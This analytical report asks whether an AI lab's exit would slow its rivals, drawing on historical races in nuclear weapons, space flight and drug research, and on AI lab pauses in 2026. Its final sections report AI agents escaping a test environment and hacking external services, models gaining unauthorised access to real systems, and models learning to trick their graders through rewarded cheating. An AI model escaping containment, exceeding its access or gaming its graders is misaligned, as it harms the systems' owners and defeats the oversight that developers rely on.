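Several labs started in the months after ChatGPT's release. Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 and told Tucker Carlson in April that he was starting late but wanted to offer a third option besides OpenAI and Google. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris that spring and raised €105 million within weeks, before they had a product. They told investors that a few American companies were coming to control generative AI and that Europe had no serious contender. In China, Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, announced in February 2023 that he would put $50 million of his own money into building China's OpenAI. Moonshot started in March and raised about $1 billion a year later in a round led by Alibaba.

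These founders described themselves in relation to OpenAI, which suggests that its success influenced them. But founders raising money have a reason to cite the best-known success in the field, and some of the capacity existed before ChatGPT. Zhipu dates from 2019 and MiniMax from 2021. DeepSeek opened in July 2023, but the hedge fund that paid for it had started buying Nvidia chips by the thousands before ChatGPT came out.

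The surge of money also helped OpenAI's closest rival. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, eight months after Microsoft extended its partnership with OpenAI in a deal reportedly worth $10 billion. Amazon lacked a strong model of its own, so it had good reason to back another lab once Microsoft, its competitor in cloud computing, was backing OpenAI.

Suppliers also invest to create customers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Oracle joined a $270 million funding round for the Canadian developer Cohere in June 2023 and provides the cloud service on which Cohere trains its models. It also records a partnership between Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML. A supplier like Oracle gains from having several competing buyers, whichever lab leads.

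Most new companies that followed ChatGPT did not compete with it. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, attribute 6% of new firms in China to generative AI, but these were small companies that used the technology to start up more cheaply. They increase demand for AI but not the number of labs developing it.

### Other explanations for the boom

Cheap capital does not explain the start of the boom. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from almost zero in early 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023, so borrowing became more expensive just as investment rose. Apple has similar access to capital but did not try to build frontier models on the same scale, and its yearly capital spending stayed between about $9 billion and $13 billion from 2021 to 2025. A general cause, such as the 2025 tax law that let American companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, is therefore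 unlikely to account for most of the increase.

**Customer demand** is harder to rule out as a reason for the spending. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) describes the strong cloud growth that both companies reported in October 2026. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. A company with paying customers would build data centres whatever OpenAI did. But ChatGPT also created much of this demand by showing people what a chatbot could do. It is unclear how much later customers would have discovered this without ChatGPT, and the spending figures can't be used to work it out.

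Falling costs could have raised or lowered spending. When a model becomes cheaper to run, companies need fewer chips for the same work, but customers use it more. Taboga thinks the increase in use was the larger effect after R1. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The leading labs caused some of the fall in costs, so lower costs are partly another way a leader speeds up the field.

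Government policy and chip supply mainly make the timing of investment harder to interpret. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT, and Chinese authorities have since supported local labs with state-guided funds and vouchers for computing power. Chinese investment after ChatGPT might therefore be a response to US export controls as much as to ChatGPT. In the United States, companies could not buy all the AI chips they wanted in 2023, so the change in the investment trend in 2024 may reflect when Nvidia could deliver chips rather than when executives decided to buy them. Supply still limits spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late.

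Together, the timing and the comparison with Apple suggest that something specific to AI raised spending. But because ChatGPT was a single release that every company saw on the same day, this evidence cannot show whether companies were responding to OpenAI's success or to the value of the technology itself. Comparing each company's spending plans from before November 2022 with its plans a few months later would help more than comparing annual totals, since plans change sooner than deliveries.

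### If the leader left

Investors could react to a lab's exit in opposite ways. If the lab had been a large buyer of computing power, its suppliers would look less valuable, as Nvidia did after R1, and might invest less. The surviving labs would look more valuable if the departing lab had mainly been taking their customers. Zhipu lost a third of its value when a close competitor arrived, and its shares might well have recovered if Moonshot had then closed. A higher share price lets a company raise the same money by selling a smaller stake, which makes it easier for the survivors to fill the gap.

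The freed investment would probably be small compared with total investment. If the departing lab had been raising $30 billion a year from private investors and half of that went to its rivals, the $15 billion would be about 2% of what the four large companies plan to spend in 2026. It would make more difference to a company such as Mistral, which has no search engine or cloud business to fund its AI work. While chips are scarce, some of the extra money would just go to higher chip prices.

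Existing contracts would delay either effect. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its spending for the year. Chips already installed would also keep working. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry seriously slows itself down. If they spent that much, the year's purchases would be about 38% of their six-year total. If an exit led them to spend 20% less, they would end the year with about 8% less equipment, and in Gan's calibration their research would be running about 4% slower. The slowdown would approach 11% only if the cut lasted for years. The 20% cut is hypothetical, but the example shows that a fall in investment has a proportionally much smaller effect on *d*.

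In late 2026, wolajacy, who opposes a pause, predicted a much larger effect in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026). The essay attributes AI progress to steadily improving computer chips and growing investment, which depends on momentum and market mood. Wolajacy argues that momentum, once lost, will be hard to restart, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", the name for past periods when AI funding collapsed. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

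The example in the post is a crisis at Nvidia, whose board removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 12 November 2026 and reinstated him eleven days later. By then Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 29% from their level at the end of October, despite strong results, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). His return added almost $1 trillion to the company's value in a day. Two days later the shares dropped more than 8%, according to Tangermann's *Nvidia Stock Has Now Fallen* (2026).

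The episode shows that investors can turn against the sector for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, but it had several causes. Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, also lists a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and bad news on inflation. The investor David Cahn (2026) argues in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* that shares were falling because spending on infrastructure had become unsustainable, while the technology was improving faster than ever. If he is right, spending could fall sharply without any lab leaving, and a later researcher might wrongly attribute the drop to an exit that happened at the same time.

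The companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, has also shrunk. It totalled $62 billion in the year to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier, and was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the latest quarter. A company that must borrow to build data centres can't ignore nervous stock-market investors the way it could if it paid out of profits. So the momentum argument is stronger in late 2026 than it would have been in 2023.

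However, the business now has a large income. Past AI winters came after systems failed to do what their makers had promised, whereas a lab that stopped because its models were becoming dangerous would still have customers who wanted them. Investors also did not obviously lose interest when the industry first talked of slowing down. On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked all labs to pace themselves, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On 29 September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a report cited in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI was still looking for the money and nobody had yet slowed down much.

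Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a halt in AI development would be extremely long, since people would not forget about something so valuable. She and wolajacy could both be partly right, because a slump in funding might last for years and still end. But both are discussing a halt to the whole field. When only one lab leaves, its customers take their money to the others. For one lab's exit to stop the momentum, investors would have to believe that the remaining labs would soon stop too, or that governments would make them.

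## Rivals that succeeded or dropped out in weapons, space and drug research

No leading AI lab has yet left the field for good, but competitors have left weapons programmes, the space race and drug research. In each of these fields, one side's success has also sometimes changed what the others did. Most of these episodes ended long enough ago that historians and economists have studied the internal records.

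### The Soviet bomb before and after Hiroshima

The Soviet Union started an atomic bomb project in 1942, three years before the United States dropped its first bomb. Soviet spies had obtained a British report that judged a bomb feasible. The physicist Georgy Flyorov had also written to Stalin that British and American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, which he took as a sign of secret military work. But the project stayed small, and in the spring of 1944 its main laboratory had fewer than a hundred staff. That autumn its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, complained to Lavrenty Beria, the chief of the secret police, about how little uranium and support he had.

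The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 20 August Stalin's government created a Special Committee under Beria to run all work on atomic energy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after Hiroshima. Weeks earlier, the CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The CIA estimated that by 1950 between 330,000 and 460,000 people were working on the Soviet project.

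Soviet physicists learned little from Hiroshima about whether an atomic bomb was feasible, because they already had the spies' reports. But the bombing convinced the people who controlled the money. Beria could not judge the physics himself and had suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste resources. ChatGPT's success seems to have persuaded Google's managers in a similar way.

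Stalin also learned from Hiroshima that the United States had a weapon he lacked. The evidence that a bomb could work and the pressure to compete came on the same day, so nobody can separate their effects. Germany's defeat three months earlier had freed people and factories, and the project would probably have grown somewhat anyway. But an expansion on this scale, ordered within two weeks of the bombing, is hard to explain without it.

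Historians disagree about how much the Soviet Union gained from copying. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed it closely. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. His estimate seems reasonable, because in 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design that was lighter than the copy and about twice as powerful.

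The American government also gave information away when it published the Smyth report six days after Hiroshima. This official history of the project described the methods that had worked for producing bomb material, but not the design of the bomb. A Soviet publisher printed about 30,000 copies in Russian. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Michael Gordin stresses how useful the report was, because any engineer could read it, while Beria let only a few people see the spies' material.

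The Soviet Union was short of uranium, which neither source could supply. Kurchatov estimated that the roughly 100 tonnes Soviet teams found in Germany in 1945 saved him about a year. AI labs that copy a rival's method face a similar limit, because they still need the chips to use it.

### The German project that had already stopped

The United States and Britain started the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, mainly because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany gave up the attempt in 1942, when its army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. The Allies did not know this, so they kept racing Germany for more than two years afterward.

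British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), but they seem to have made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found conclusive evidence of this. Stan Norris, biographer of the project's director, General Leslie Groves, says in a comment under Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, that the evidence had convinced Groves by about the start of December, and that Groves tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working.

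The project did not slow down after Germany surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that he did not think the laboratory had ever worked harder to speed things up than between the surrender and the bombing of Japan. This suggests that fear of Germany was not the only thing driving the work.

By then the project had other reasons to continue. As early as May 1943, its military planners had discussed using the first bomb on the Japanese fleet. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, recalled in *Leaving the Bomb Project* that Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The government had also spent well over a billion dollars, and the scientists were months away from finding out whether the bomb worked. According to CERN Courier, few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to go on, even though they knew that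 Japan could not build a bomb.

Rotblat left in December 1944. He later said that his reason for being there had disappeared once he learned that Germany had abandoned its project. Wellerstein reports a more complicated explanation from the historian Andrew Brown, who argues that the British wanted to remove scientists without British nationality from their team because some French colleagues had caused a diplomatic row with Groves, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. His wife and family were also trapped in Poland. Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for eight months after the dinner with Groves, which makes the news about Germany the more likely trigger.

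Whatever his motives, his departure could not influence anyone, because he agreed before he left to tell his colleagues that he was worried about his wife, and he did not publish his reasons until 1985.

A leading AI lab's rivals would also have other reasons to continue, since they compete with one another. The Manhattan Project is an extreme case, because a government at war was paying for it and no shareholder could object to the cost. But its leaders quickly replaced one reason for continuing with another, and the same could happen in any large project whose staff want to finish it.

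### Giving up a weapon on principle

Governments have sometimes considered stopping because a weapon was too dangerous to build. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, a committee of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer advised the United States against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Most members hoped American restraint would set an example. President Truman rejected the advice in January 1950.

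Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that American restraint would not have worked. He thought Stalin and Beria would have seen a halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and carried on in either case. He was guessing about a choice they never faced, but he knew the programme from the inside and by then had no reason to defend it. Soviet physicists had also started work on the hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision.

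The United States left one arms race in November 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then set up Biopreparat, a secret programme that grew to employ tens of thousands of people behind a civilian front. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that people in the Soviet programme had not believed Nixon's announcement.

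Biopreparat is the clearest case in which a rival sped up after a leader withdrew, but the withdrawal may not have caused it. Soviet biologists were lobbying for money to catch up in genetic engineering, and military funding was the easiest to get. If the disbelief that Alibek describes was widespread, Soviet leaders were not trying to fill a gap, because they did not think the United States had withdrawn.

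### Sputnik and the Moon race

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The United States already knew that a satellite was feasible and had announced plans for one in 1955. It launched Explorer 1 119 days after Sputnik. An army team had flown a similar rocket in 1956, but the government had given the satellite project to the navy. The first American response was therefore to let the army team use a nearly finished rocket, much as AI labs respond to rivals by releasing models they have already trained sooner than planned.

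Congress then raised the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, from about $40 million to $134 million, and created the space agency NASA in 1958. But President Eisenhower resisted a costly race, and NASA's spending stayed below 1% of the federal budget until 1961. That April the Soviet Union put the first person, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit. Six weeks later President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing. The table shows NASA's spending by fiscal year, which then ended on 30 June.

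| Fiscal year | NASA spending ($ billion) | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 1961 | 0.7 | 0.9% |
| 1963 | 2.6 | 2.3% |
| 1966 | 5.9 | 4.4% |
| 1969 | 4.3 | 2.3% |
| 1972 | 3.4 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.3 | 1.0% |

A rival's success can raise spending enormously, but it took a second Soviet success and a new president to raise US space spending that much. At the peak, about 400,000 people worked on the Moon programme, most of them for contractors. The programme added to the total effort in spaceflight, unlike a code red that moves an AI lab's engineers from one chatbot team to another.

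Winning the race to the Moon did not start the decline in NASA's spending shown in the second half of the table. By the time Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, three weeks after the end of the 1969 fiscal year, spending had already fallen by more than a third from its peak, adjusted for inflation. It fell by about 14% a year in the three years before the landing and by about 11% a year in the three years after. NASA had finished paying for its launch sites and most of the development of its rockets, while the Vietnam War and new social programmes competed for money. Winning may have stopped the budget from recovering, since Nixon turned down proposals for a Mars expedition soon afterwards.

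The Soviet Union approved its own crewed Moon landing only in August 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech. Its Moon rocket, the N1, failed in both test launches in 1969, the second less than three weeks before Apollo 11. After the Americans landed first, Soviet engineers launched the N1 twice more, in 1971 and 1972, and both launches failed. Meanwhile, the government shifted effort to space stations and put the first one into orbit in April 1971. It suspended the N1 in 1974.

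By that time the United States had left the Moon. Its last landing was in December 1972, and nobody landed there again for more than fifty years. The Soviet Union could have had the Moon to itself but gave up, partly because its rocket had never worked and partly because landing second would have brought little prestige and there were no customers to serve. If an AI lab closed, its customers would still be there, so the remaining labs would have a much stronger reason to step in and serve them.

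### When a competing drug fails

Drug research offers thousands of exits to study, while the handful of national programmes is too few to separate the effect of an exit from everything else that was going on. Companies test each drug in three phases of human trials, which they must publicly register, and they usually announce when they abandon a drug. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects (each one drug for one disease) that entered phase II between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is the first serious test of whether a drug works, and only about 16% of the projects that reach it end in an approved drug.

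When a competitor drops a project, a company may conclude that its own drug will also fail, or that it will have the market to itself. To separate the two, Krieger sorted competitors by whether they were treating the same disease and whether their drugs worked by the same mechanism. He then compared companies that had heard such news in the past two quarters with companies that had not, but whose projects were the same age and for the same disease.

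| The abandoned project | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | +109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | −5% (not statistically significant) |

So companies reacted to what they learned about their own drugs and, on average, barely reacted to losing a competitor. For example, in 2018, after the study period, Incyte announced the failure of epacodastat, a cancer drug that blocked an enzyme called IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of its own IDO drug and cited the competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

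Krieger argues that the result is not explained by companies independently discovering a shared flaw in drugs with the same mechanism at about the same time. Companies did not drop projects more often in the months before the news, and the effect was similar when he looked only at young projects, most of which could not yet have finished their own trials.

The 109% increase was from a low base, as companies dropped about 1.2% of the projects in a typical quarter. If that rate doubles for half a year, about 5 projects in 100 stop instead of between 2 and 3. Krieger also used a broader definition that counts projects companies had quietly stopped working on, and found a similar relative increase from a quarterly rate of 4%. By the same calculation, 16 projects in 100 stop instead of 8. Even when the closest possible competitor failed, more than four in five companies carried on for at least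 the next six months. For the closest competitors, the extra exits all came in the first six months.

Companies with projects in phase III, the last and largest trials, did not react when a competitor failed in phase II, because they had better evidence of their own. Likewise, Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb could not make the Americans doubt their own project. When the Americans learned that German physicists had given up, they had been running a nuclear reactor for two years, and Germany had never had a working one.

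In markets with few rivals, companies became significantly less likely to drop a project after a competitor with a different mechanism had failed. This is gap-filling, and frontier AI is also a market with few rivals. However, the study shows only that these companies kept going and did not measure whether they sped up.

Companies also seem to take more risks when they have competitors. Projects with more than the median of five rivals using the same mechanism were 24% more likely to end at any given point. Krieger attributes this to companies taking on riskier drugs when they expect to learn from one another's results. If that is right, losing a leader would make the others more cautious about unproven ideas, because fewer labs would be testing them.

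### Do drug companies match each other's spending?

Krieger observed whether projects continued or ended, but not how much companies spent on them. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) uses confidential spending data from ten American and European drug companies that did about a quarter of the world's drug research. The data are broken down by research programme, such as treatments for high blood pressure that block a particular enzyme. If the companies were racing, each should have spent more on a programme when its competitors did.

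The correlation between drug companies' research spending was very weak, and it disappeared when Cockburn and Henderson allowed for scientific advances that would have attracted all the companies at once. Cockburn described the results again in *Risk and Return* (1999), a collection published by the Office of Health Economics, a British research group. He said that a company's spending on a programme depended almost entirely on what it had spent the year before, since companies seldom start or stop programmes and usually fund them steadily for three to five years.

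Competitors' success did matter. A company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average, measured by important patents per dollar, was about 2% more productive itself. Cockburn and Henderson tested whether a rival's discovery leaves fewer for everyone else, and found instead that companies benefited from each other's success.

As a rough illustration, suppose a leading AI lab did 30% of the field's work, and its exit cut by 10% the average productivity of the rivals that the remaining labs could learn from. If the drug result carried over, the remaining labs would slow by about 2%, and the field's loss would rise from 30% to 31.4%. That would be enough to support the weak claim but far from enough for the strong one.

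Cockburn lists reasons for caution. Ten companies is a small sample, and the data cover drug discovery, not development in trials. A weak correlation could also come from racing, if companies that fall behind give up while those in front relax. And drug research offers many prizes, so a company that loses one race can still make money with a slightly different drug. AI also offers many prizes, but AI labs' spending has not been smooth.

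### Disk-drive makers behind the leader

Disk-drive makers competed mainly on how much data a drive could store per square inch. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that firms trailing the leader innovated more. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or faced many new entrants, conditions in which a firm should care less about any one rival. This makes it more likely that trailing firms were responding to the leader and not simply improving faster because they had more room to improve.

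One explanation is that a leader that launches a better drive mostly replaces its own sales, while a follower takes customers from others. Igami modeled the same industry with data from 1981 to 1998 and estimated that reluctance to replace their own sales explains at least 51% of established firms' lag behind new entrants in adopting new technology. By this logic, if the leader left, the second-place firm would take the lead and have less to gain from its next product. The others would still try to catch up, but the new leader would be advancing more slowly.

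How much the field loses also depends on the leader's share of the innovation. *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* (Gilbert, 2006) gives the example of a dominant firm that spends twice as much on research as each of eight equally capable rivals. The firm has only a 20% chance of making the next breakthrough, because its rivals do 80% of the research.

A leader may even hold back its followers' original work. *Strategic Knowledge Disclosure* (Lee, 2010) examined disk-drive makers from 1987 to 1999. After leading firms disclosed knowledge about their core technology, trailing firms were more likely to imitate them and slower to introduce next-generation products of their own. Leaders may choose to disclose when they are already well ahead, which would produce some of the same pattern. But if the same holds in AI, a Chinese lab that copies American models might put more effort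 into its own methods after the American leader left.

### What rivals would learn from a safety-motivated exit

These cases fit the idea that competitors slow down when a rival's exit reveals something about whether the project can succeed, as in Moscarini and Squintani's survivor's-curse model, and otherwise mostly carry on. The idea still needs a proper test, because Krieger sorted exits by disease and mechanism rather than by the company's reason for quitting, and the reasons companies gave were usually that the drug did not work or was unsafe. A researcher could compare these exits with those of companies that ran out of money or changed strategy. If the idea is right, competitors working on the same mechanism should react much less to a bankruptcy.

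A lab that leaves AI because it thinks the technology is dangerous does not fit neatly into either group. In drug research, safety is a technical matter because regulators will not approve a drug that harms too many patients. If one company's drug damages the liver, a competitor whose drug works the same way may never be able to sell its own. AI companies face no comparable approval process in most countries, and the most serious risks come from future systems and would affect everyone. A rival could therefore fully believe the departing lab's warning and still expect to make money from its own next model.

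The rival would have a stronger reason to stop if the danger threatened its own business. Suppose a lab found that models trained by a certain method sabotaged the software they wrote, that more capable models did it more, and that no known technique removed the behaviour. Customers would not pay for such a model, whoever made it. A lab that shut down and published those experiments would be in much the same position as Incyte.

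Rivals would also ask whether the problem came from a method they shared. Krieger cites a study of 142 projects at the drug company AstraZeneca. About half of the safety failures in human trials came from the drug's intended target, which competing drugs may share, and half came from side effects on other parts of the body. A rival AI lab could similarly decide that the fault lay in the departing lab's training data. It would be most likely to do so if its own tests had found nothing wrong, just as companies with drugs in phase III ignored competitors' failures in phase II. The leading labs are so close together that each has plenty of evidence about its own models.

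Rivals might not believe the warning at all. Alibek's colleagues thought Nixon was lying, and Sakharov expected Stalin to think the same of Truman. A company that closes gives up its revenue, so its warning is easier to believe than a government's promise about secret laboratories. But rivals would have more reason to doubt a company that only pauses, because it keeps its customers and may gain from a reputation for caution.

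Judging by the drug data, AI labs would drop perhaps 3 to 8 more projects in every hundred over the following six months if they found the evidence as relevant as drug companies find the failure of their closest competitor. Even that would overstate *d*, because a company that drops one project usually spends the money on another. An AI lab that abandoned a dangerous training method would probably move its researchers to a different one. The field would slow much more only if the labs had no other promising method.

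## What rivals did when an AI lab held back

Since 2022, AI labs have several times kept a model back, stopped part of their training or promised to go more slowly. No lab left the field, but each episode is a small natural experiment, because one lab changed its behaviour while observers could watch the others. An episode would be most informative about *d* if the lab held back for reasons unconnected with its rivals, told them at once, and continued long enough for them to change their plans. No episode meets all three conditions.

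| Episode | How long | When rivals could know | What rivals did next | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its first Claude unreleased | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | March 2023, apart from rumours | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 | OpenAI had a similar model ready |
| Open letter asks all labs to pause training | Six months requested | March 2023 | No lab paused | GPT-4 had just come out |
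| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners | 7 April to 9 June 2026 | At once | In September OpenAI also gave its Astra model to a small group first | Fear of AI-assisted hacking |
| US government makes Anthropic withdraw its two best models | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | At once | Rivals went on selling theirs | The government then restricted OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Two weeks in summer 2026, longer for its largest run | Early August in part, 18 August in full | Anthropic disclosed its own pause and released new models | OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face |
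| Anthropic pauses riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks in summer 2026 | 31 August | OpenAI gave Astra to a small group on 1 September | Claude models had entered real computer systems |
| Four lab heads endorse slower development | No halt | 12 September 2026 | OpenAI promised to match one of Anthropic's commitments | Approaching elections, pressure from Congress |
| OpenAI pauses training again | September 2026, end date unclear | By 26 September | Anthropic delayed its next training run from November | OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment again |
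| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | At least six weeks, November 2026 to January 2027 | 30 November | OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry the same day | Anthropic had just listed its shares |

The third column rules out some explanations. Anthropic had resumed most of the training by the time it disclosed its summer pause, so no rival could have sped up or slowed down in response while the pause lasted.

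### A chatbot and an open letter

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In March 2023 the company explained that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It was acting on a belief in the pacesetter effect. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4. By then, it thought the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

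Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude delayed the chatbot boom by a few months at most. If the company had launched Claude in July 2022 and the public had taken to it as it later took to ChatGPT, the boom would have started about five months sooner. That estimate is generous, because few people had heard of Anthropic. The delay ended when OpenAI, which had a similar model, was willing to release it.

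If a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot did hurry OpenAI into launching ChatGPT, then Anthropic's decision to hold the chatbot back did not spare its rivals from pressure. OpenAI could not have known that Anthropic meant to wait, and might not have believed it if told.

An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so labs would not have known what to do with the extra time.

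If Felstead is right, one lab stopping first might have made it easier for the others to stop. Amodei's explanation would make the letter poor evidence about 2026, when he thinks extra time has become valuable. Both explanations could be true, though Amodei has an interest in his, which leaves out competition. Either way, the letter doesn't show how rivals respond to a pause, because no lab paused.

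In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. Anthropic was predicting that its rivals would carry on, but no leading lab had publicly paused at that point, so it could base this prediction only on its knowledge of the companies.

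### Claude Mythos, withheld and then withdrawn

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, earlier than it had intended. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* links the earlier date to an error in the company's content management system that had made information about the model public. Only members of Project Glasswing, an industry group that Anthropic formed around the model, could use it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that seven weeks later the company had made enough progress on safeguards to promise all customers models of similar ability. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June.

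While Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview for nine weeks, rivals could still tell that such a model was possible, and outside testing confirmed it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Exactly four months after the April announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model, Astra. The two companies measure such abilities differently, and OpenAI may already have been on course for this level. But followers usually take about four months to match a leader, so there is no sign that withholding Mythos slowed rivals.

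OpenAI did release Astra in a similar way, giving it on 1 September only to a small group that included the US government and companies in its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI would probably have been careful with Astra even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone. OpenAI's own safety policy, written in 2023, already required extra safeguards at this level of danger, and by August the Trump administration was also working on a process for evaluating models before release.

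One advantage of treating the forced withdrawal in June as an experiment is that Anthropic did not choose its timing. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Willison (2026) records that the government lifted the order on 30 June and that Anthropic restored access the next day.

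Rivals gained little time. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and 19 days is too short to train a model or order more chips. OpenAI was offering companies free use of its coding tool that month, but it had been pursuing Anthropic's coding customers since the spring. The government's order also threatened rivals. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that the flaws were minor, that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. A competitor that agreed would have had as much reason to worry about its own next launch as to welcome the order. Rivals face no such threat when a lab closes by choice, so they might respond more aggressively than they did in June.

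### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August, when the company described these steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

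OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work during the pause, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), which notes that the company had never before paused any development over safety. The visible effect was a delay of some weeks to Astra, part of which OpenAI attributed to extra safety work after the pause.

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its own safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* treated the two positions as a public split. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

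Anthropic probably stopped this training before OpenAI announced anything on 18 August, although this sequence makes it seem that Anthropic followed OpenAI's example within a fortnight. Anthropic stopped after incidents of its own, which it had reported on 30 July, and had resumed most of the training by the end of August. It may already have been pausing when it published the report in which it said no pause was necessary. At most, OpenAI's announcement made Anthropic more willing to reveal what it had done.

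OpenAI did influence Anthropic earlier in the summer in a different way, by disclosing the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) credits that disclosure with prompting an investigation, in which Anthropic found that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three cases. OpenAI's models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown flaw, which also convinced Anthropic that it needed to strengthen its own test environments. The two labs use similar methods, like the drug companies that reacted most in Krieger's data. Both blamed part of the problem on reinforcement learning that rewards cheating.

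This is the clearest case since 2022 of one lab's trouble slowing another. But Anthropic was reacting to an accident, and would have had the same reason to investigate even if OpenAI had fixed its security without pausing. If a lab closed and published similar evidence, the evidence might slow its rivals without the closure adding anything.

Anthropic also revealed two earlier interruptions. In February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to trick its graders. In April it froze all changes to its production reinforcement-learning environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. Around the same time it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. It still released Claude Opus 4.8 in May and Fable 5 in June, so outsiders who judged its speed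 by its releases would not have guessed that any work had stopped.

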